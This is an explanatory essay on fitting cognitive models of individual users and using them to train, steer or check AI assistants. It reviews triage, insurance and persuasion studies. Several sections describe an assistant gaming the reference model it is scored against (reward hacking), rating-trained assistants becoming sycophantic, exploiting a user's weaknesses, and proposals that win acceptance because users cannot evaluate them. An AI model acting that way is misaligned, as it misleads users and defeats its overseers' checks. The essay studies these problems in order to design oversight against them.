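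*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming a flawless reasoner inside each person. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and bases purification on the second. This answers the objection about psychology, but consistency alone doesn't decide between $7.12 and $3.12, since a person could use either consistently. In their reply to Hausman, *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

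### Asking what the person endorses

When there is no outside standard, the assistant can raise the conflict with the person, as with the hiring manager who favoured elite universities. Infante and colleagues describe how the statistician Leonard Savage worked through a conflict of his own in the 1950s. He considered two choices between gambles and later laid them out as prizes for 100 lottery tickets.

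| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Many people share these preferences, which violate Savage's own theory of rational choice. As the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under gambles 1 and 2, and the same under gambles 3 and 4, so he thought they should make no difference to either choice. On the remaining tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. After seeing this, Savage changed his mind and preferred gamble 3 to gamble 4.

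Savage thought he had corrected an error, but he may instead have formed a new preference because he wanted to agree with his theory. We can't tell which from his reflection, though it did give him a choice he was willing to defend. That choice is a better guide for an assistant acting on his behalf than an answer from a formula he has never seen.

Asking people directly also has problems. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which some people changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument for one side. They also note that people's statements about their own values can depend on trivial details such as the order of the questions. They therefore doubt that developers can simply use people's own assessments of their rationality. An assistant that chooses the wording could steer its user towards an answer and then treat that answer as her considered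 view.

The assistant can at least test for this. It could tell Ana that route B saves 4 minutes on four days out of five and ask which route she prefers, then ask again a week later, this time mentioning first that B saves nothing on one day out of five. It should give her the same facts both times and no recommendation. If she gives the same answer, the assistant has reasonable evidence that she endorses her choice. If her answer changes with the wording, she may have no settled preference, and the assistant should not invent one. It can tell her that route B is slightly faster on average and let her decide each morning.

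## Using the model to direct or check an assistant

A fitted model of Nadia can help her only once developers connect it to her assistant. The simplest way is to let the reference model choose and have the assistant carry out the choice. This works for picking a train from a timetable, but the reference model can't write to her landlord or read a tenancy agreement. For such tasks the assistant itself, usually a language model, has to behave as the reference model would. Researchers have tried to achieve this through both training and instructions.

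### Training on the reference's decisions

In *LLM-ACTR*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to copy an ACT-R model of a factory manager, who has to save production time in one of two departments without causing too many defects. The ACT-R model starts with a novice's intuitions and moves towards an expert's calculations as its rules receive rewards and penalties. The researchers trained Llama 2 on 2,012 of the ACT-R model's simulated decisions. They also condensed the logs of the ACT-R model's reasoning steps into a list of numbers, which they added to one of Llama 2's early layers.

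On problems kept out of training, the average negative log-likelihood fell from 0.904 to 0.65, slightly better than the 0.69 a coin toss would score with two possible decisions. The trained model typically gave a 52% probability to the decision the ACT-R model made, so it had hardly learned to imitate the ACT-R model. Adding the reasoning steps helped only slightly. The study used no choices made by real managers.

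A language model may learn a reference's style of reasoning from the reference's decisions alone. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a control experiment that replaced human choices with those of a program that maximises expected value. The researchers rewarded a language model for predicting these choices accurately and formatting its answers correctly, and its written reasoning came to rely mainly on calculating expected values. But a language model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it produced its answer.

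It can also matter whether the assistant learns from the reference's guesses or from the person's actual choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on simulated travellers. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the traveller prefers. The reference is an ideal reasoner that gives a probability to every possible set of preferences and revises these after each choice using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. One copy of a language model learned from the reference's recommendations, and another from the travellers' true choices. The first copy later agreed with the reference 84% of the time and the second 69%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

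This measure favours the copy that learned from the reference, so it doesn't show which copy would please travellers more. Still, there is a plausible reason to train on the reference's guesses. After one round, nobody can know whether a traveller cares more about price or stops. Training on the true choice rewards the model for answers the evidence doesn't yet support, while the reference's recommendation always follows from the evidence.

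The copy also gave its most likely flight a higher probability than the reference gave its own. If Nadia's assistant understated the reference's uncertainty in this way, it would ask her too rarely.

### Training on an equation

Developers can also reward a language model for obeying a cognitive equation. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published records run from 1674 to 1913. One of their equations describes how a person's belief in a defendant's guilt changes with the evidence:

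odds of guilt afterwards = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance of guilt, which is odds of 0.25, and then hears testimony with a strength of 8. Under Bayes' rule, the odds become 2, a 67% chance. A judge who underreacts to evidence, with a β of 0.5, reaches 41%, while one who neglects the starting odds, with an α of 0.5, reaches 80%.

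Large language models could roughly follow such rules when the researchers put them in the prompt, but small ones could not do so consistently. The researchers therefore trained three small models, rewarding them more the closer their stated belief came to the equation's result. On parameter values outside the training range, the training cut the average error by 26.5%. The remaining error averaged 0.17 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model that should have been 60% sure of guilt could easily be 40% or 80% sure.

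Training all three models only on the equation above increased their errors from about 0.19 to 0.26 in tests of a different pattern, motivated updating, in which people hold on to beliefs they favour. If developers train Nadia's assistant on the wrong theory of how she reasons, it could end up reasoning less like her than it did before.

Cheng and colleagues also used real verdicts. They fitted α, β and a threshold for conviction to each of 446 court sessions, then put the fitted values for ten sessions into language models' prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80% of those sessions' verdicts when given the values and 71% when given a written description of the same tendencies. For two Llama models, the description worked slightly better. The researchers call the fitted values the judge's, but the values describe a court session rather than a person, because each session contained many cases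 and juries helped decide them. The match rates are also for the same sessions used to fit the values, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would match new verdicts.

### Steering by attributes

It takes less effort to measure a few attributes of a person, such as risk aversion, and tell the assistant to decide like someone with those scores. This leaves out most of what a cognitive model contains, because the scores summarise what the person tends to choose but don't describe how they choose it.

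*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 62 medical triage scenarios for DARPA's In the Moment programme. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the choices as high or low on one of six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and utilitarianism. The prompt described the attribute and asked the model to decide like someone high or low on it.

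The researchers then used a voting method to counteract the model's own bias. They ran the model five times with a prompt for the target trait and five times with a prompt for its opposite, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose the target is high risk aversion, and the model chooses treatment A twice and treatment B three times. A simple majority would select B. But if the model chooses B all five times when prompted for low risk aversion, A ends with 2 votes and B with −2. A wins because the risk-averse prompt moved the model towards it.

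With both the prompt and the voting, Llama 2 13B matched the label 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones, compared with about 50% for each without steering. An unsteered model scores about 50% overall whatever its leanings, because it gives the same answer whether the target is high or low. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) used prompts without the voting on four newer models and got 66% to 75%.

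These averages can hide a strong bias towards the model's own values. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) enlarged the triage set to 200 scenarios. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it was right for 88% of the high targets but only 22% of the low ones. The paper's method makes the model list the relevant facts, weight them, discard those with little weight and add up a score for each action. This raised accuracy to 68% on the low targets and 90.5% on the high ones. Newer models may have a smaller gap, but a developer should still report the two figures separately, because an assistant that treats everybody as a utilitarian could appear well aligned on average.

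Another method changes the language model's internal activity. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) measures a language model's risk preferences from many repeated choices, finds a matching pattern inside the network, and adds or subtracts it. The change also affected tasks unlike the original choices, such as writing about risk. That may be a disadvantage for a personal assistant, because in the Cross-Centaur experiments people's choices in one kind of task barely predicted their choices in another. If Nadia is cautious about insurance, steering her assistant to match might also make it recommend holidays that are too cautious for her.

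### Comparing methods on health insurance

*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu et al., 2025), another study in the DARPA programme, compared language models with an older kind of AI. The older system stores past decisions with an analysis of each. For a new decision, it looks up similar cases, uses them to estimate how much risk tolerance each option would reflect, and picks the option whose estimate is closest to the target. It learned from 5,000 insurance questions. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were prompted without examples, using the same voting method as Hu and colleagues.

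The test had 1,000 questions and three invented customers: Alex, who avoids all risk (0.0), Brie, who is in the middle (0.5), and Chad, who accepts it readily (1.0). Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 89.2% for the older system, 89.2% for GPT-4 and 89.5% for GPT-5. But the language models were nearly perfect on Alex and Chad and much worse on Brie, for whom the older system was more accurate. If GPT-5 had been perfect on Alex and Chad, its average would imply 68.5% for Brie.

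Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without borrowing the language used for the extremes. The labels may also have contributed. The original dataset had no customer with a risk tolerance of 0.5, so the researchers used a neural network to estimate how much risk tolerance each option reflected. The older system could learn the patterns in the network's estimates from its 5,000 examples, but the language models could not.

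Most real people are closer to Brie than to Alex or Chad. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses a language model to score each option on each attribute, then a simple formula to pick the option whose scores are closest to the target. Because the method doesn't describe the person in words, the target can be 0.5 or any other number. The study tested artificial combinations of attributes, not the profiles of real people.

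### Matching real medics

Among these steering studies, only McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, fitted an AI's settings to real individuals. They had 64 military medical staff make triage decisions, and scored each person on four attributes:

- how far they put patients who were not to blame for the situation first
- how far they favoured their own unit
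- how much they protected their own safety
- whether they searched for more casualties or stayed with the current patient

For each participant, the researchers then selected the best- and worst-matching AI settings. Participants saw decisions made with both settings and by an unsteered AI. The steered AI matched the targets significantly better than the unsteered AI did when the targets came from real participants and covered all four attributes.

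Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, and in forced choices they picked the steered AI over the unsteered one 85% of the time. The correlation between alignment and trust was only about 0.23, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The scores also predicted behaviour in a less scripted virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which people treated casualties. This suggests the scores describe more about the medics than their answers to one set of questions, though both tests were about triage.

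### Checking for disagreements

The DARPA programme also set out to produce a single alignment score for deciding how far to trust an AI, according to Turek (2024). Such a score could tell Nadia whether to use an assistant, but not which of today's bookings is wrong. For that, developers can run the assistant and the reference side by side:

1. Give both the same options and the same facts, and don't let either see the other's answer.
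2. If they agree, let the assistant act. If they disagree, make it wait.
3. Show Nadia the two answers in random order, without saying which system gave which. Ask what she would have done and which answer she stands by.
4. Correct whichever system was wrong.
5. Every so often, ask her about a few decisions on which the two agreed.

Suppose every decision has two options, and the right one is the one Nadia would stand by. The assistant is right 90% of the time and the reference 85%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

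0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.085 + 0.135 = 0.22

The first term is the assistant's errors and the second is the reference's. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions, along with what happens when both systems are wrong together on 5% of decisions.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong together on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions flagged | 220 | 150 |
| Flags that are assistant errors | 85 (39%) | 50 (33%) |
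| Assistant errors that no flag catches | 15 | 50 |
| Share of assistant errors caught | 85% | 50% |

If the reference and the assistant make independent errors, the reference is useful even though it is less accurate than the assistant. Nadia would find only about 22 of the assistant's 100 errors by reviewing 220 decisions at random, but she finds 85 by reviewing the 220 that are flagged. If the assistant makes 20 decisions a week for her, she has to settle four or five disagreements each week.

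The second column has fewer flags because the check misses half of the assistant's errors, which are as numerous as before. This is why the last step matters. About 2% of the agreed decisions are wrong when errors are independent, and about 6% when they are shared. Nadia would have to review a hundred or more agreed decisions to see the difference, so developers may need to ask occasional questions for several months.

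The table assumes that Nadia judges every flag correctly. If she judges 90% of them correctly, the share of wrong decisions falls from 10% to 3.7%, instead of to 1.5%. If she judges fewer than 61% correctly, the check leads to more wrong decisions than leaving the assistant alone, because the assistant is already right in 61% of disagreements.

Hiding the source of the answers should help her judge each one on its merits. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a similar precaution. Five critical-care doctors rated how likely each possible treatment was to help or harm the patient, without seeing the AI's advice. The study then used their ratings as the standard for judging the decisions of doctors who had seen the advice.

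The two questions in step 3 help the developer decide what to correct. Suppose the reference predicts that Nadia will take the train, the assistant books the bus, and she says, "I would have taken the train, but the bus was the better idea." The reference correctly predicted her choice but not what she endorses, so lowering her learning rate would be a mistake. If she says she can't choose, the developer should leave both systems alone and have the assistant ask her next time. One wrong prediction also doesn't justify refitting a reference that is normally wrong 15% of the time.

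### How an assistant exploits gaps in the reference

An 85% accuracy rate on ordinary decisions doesn't carry over to options that an assistant has searched for, because a more thorough search is more likely to find an option that the model scores wrongly. Suppose an assistant looks for the route that Ana's model scores highest, and the model counts only the minutes saved. One in 500 possible routes follows a fast, dangerous road and saves more time than any safe route. The assistant will recommend a dangerous route whenever its search includes one. The chance of that is 2% if it compares 10 random routes and 86% if it compares 1,000.

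This can happen even if the assistant intends no harm. Training has the same effect as searching because it reinforces whatever the reference scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. That is probably why the assistants tuned on people's ratings in PRISM-X became more sycophantic.

Developers can reduce the damage by limiting how far the assistant optimises. They can restrict Ana's assistant to routes like those in her record, or have it stop at the first route that is good enough. Cheng and colleagues used a common safeguard in training, a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. These measures make the assistant less likely to find a gap, but also less likely to find an unusually good route.

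Developers catch more of an assistant's errors when they check it against a different reference from the one it learned from. If an assistant learns to copy an 85% accurate reference perfectly, and developers then check it against the same reference, 15% of its decisions are wrong and none are flagged. A second reference with the same accuracy and independent errors would flag 85% of those wrong decisions.

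Two reference models are only as independent as the information used to build them. Developers might train Ana's assistant on an IBL model built from her travel app data, then check it with a model fitted to her choices between routes whose descriptions include traffic and lighting. This check could catch the dangerous road, which would go undetected if both models were built from the app data, however different their equations were.

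Using flags to improve the assistant also makes the check less useful. Once developers have corrected every error that the second reference can detect, only the shared errors remain. In the example with independent errors, that leaves 15 wrong decisions in 1,000, none of which will cause a flag. The developers could then mistake the absence of flags for proof that the assistant is perfect. They need to keep some of Nadia's answers out of all training, or bring in a new reference from time to time.

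### Why acceptance is weak evidence of endorsement

When an assistant proposes a change and Nadia clicks "accept", it is tempting to record that she endorses it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, analyse why this can go wrong. In their model, the user's answer depends on how much the proposal improves things for her and on how hard it is to evaluate:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × distance²)))

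The distance is how far the proposal is from the current plan. ρ is how much that distance puts Nadia off, and κ is how sharply she responds to the balance between gain and difficulty. The researchers use the square in their experiments, but other choices are possible. With a κ of 1 and a ρ of 0.5, three proposals might compare as follows.

| Proposal | Gain to Nadia | Distance | Chance that she accepts |
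|---|---|---|---|
| Take an earlier bus on Mondays | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| Replace all her tickets with a cheaper combination | 4 | 3 | 38% |
| Add a small fee for a service she won't use | −0.2 | 0.2 | 45% |

She is more likely to accept the pointless fee than the best proposal. An assistant that learned from her clicks would conclude that she dislikes saving money, when she just didn't have the time to compare tickets.

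Zhu and colleagues assume that difficulty makes people more likely to refuse. A busy person might instead approve whatever she can't check. The general form of their model allows for this because it includes the answer a user defaults to when she makes little effort. If Nadia's default favours accepting by 4 to 1, she will approve about 60% of changes that make her worse off by one point.

An assistant could try to learn how difficult she finds different proposals. Zhu and colleagues prove, under some general conditions, that the proposal that reveals most about ρ is one she will probably reject. She will accept a small, good change whatever her ρ is, and reject an enormous one almost regardless. The most informative proposal lies between these, past the point where she is equally likely to accept or reject. In the paper's example, that point is at a distance of 2. Calculating from the formula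 gives a distance of about 3 for the most informative proposal, which she would accept only about 17% of the time.

They simulated an assistant that plans for this, with users who had to reach a preferred goal within five proposals. When proposals were hard to evaluate, it succeeded in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that learned about the user but considered only the next step. When proposals were easier to evaluate, planning ahead gave no advantage. The simulated users followed the equation exactly, so the gain could be smaller with real people.

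Breaking a large proposal into parts that Nadia can judge would help with the disagreement check. She should also be able to answer "I can't tell", so that the developer doesn't mistake a guess on a difficult question for a preference.

### Consent, privacy and manipulation

If an assistant makes proposals it expects Nadia to reject, to find out what she can evaluate, it is experimenting on her and should have her permission. Her permission to book trains doesn't cover these experiments, or estimating how quickly she forgets.

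Researchers sometimes have good reasons to withhold information, but a company selling an assistant does not have the same excuse. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran a trial with DARPA in October 2025 in which medics reviewed decisions by AI that matched or opposed their own priorities. They learned only afterwards that the "medic" making the decisions was an AI. Had they known earlier, their opinion of AI could have affected their opinion of the decisions.

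The results can also be sensitive. The triage assessments estimate whether a medic favours members of their own unit and how far they put their own safety first. An army could use those scores to choose a suitable AI for the medic, or to decide on promotions. Medics who suspected that the scores would affect promotions would have a reason to answer dishonestly, which would make the scores unreliable for choosing an AI. Employers therefore need to rule out other uses before anyone takes the assessment.

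Cognitive models differ in how much of the person's record they retain. The simple learning model keeps a few values and parameters, which reveal little about any particular day. An IBL model's memory is a list of where Nadia went, when, and what happened, so if her travel records were deleted but the model was kept, most of that information would remain. If developers have trained a language model on the reference's output, her influence is even harder to remove because it is spread across the network's parameters. Keeping the reference as a separate file on her device makes it easier to inspect and delete.

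The greatest danger is that a model of someone's weaknesses can also be used to exploit them. Nadia's model gave her a 38% chance of taking the train before the late bus, and 73% the next morning. A good assistant would use this to remind her that the bus is usually better. A rail company with the same model would know when to offer her an annual ticket. If the company also had a model of context effects, it could add an inferior ticket to the menu to make the expensive one look attractive. It could also use an estimate of ρ to decide how complicated to make the terms so that she wouldn't read them.

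Cheng and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence that such models help persuaders. They trained language models as prosecutors, rewarding them for raising a simulated court's belief that the defendant was guilty. Prosecutors trained on simulated courts with various biases shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on courts that followed Bayes' rule. This held even when they had to persuade GPT-5-mini, which wasn't used in their training. The targets were all language models, so the experiments don't show how much a fitted model would help to persuade a real person.

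Restricting how the assistant uses information about a person's weaknesses makes more sense than banning its storage, which would also prevent useful help, such as reminders for someone who forgets. Nadia could let the assistant use her forgetting rate to time reminders, but not to choose when to show her an offer. The assistant could log each use for her or an auditor to read. Auditors could also replace her parameters with an average person's and see which recommendations change. If the assistant recommends the annual ticket only when her model indicates that she is still annoyed about the bus, it is probably exploiting her annoyance.
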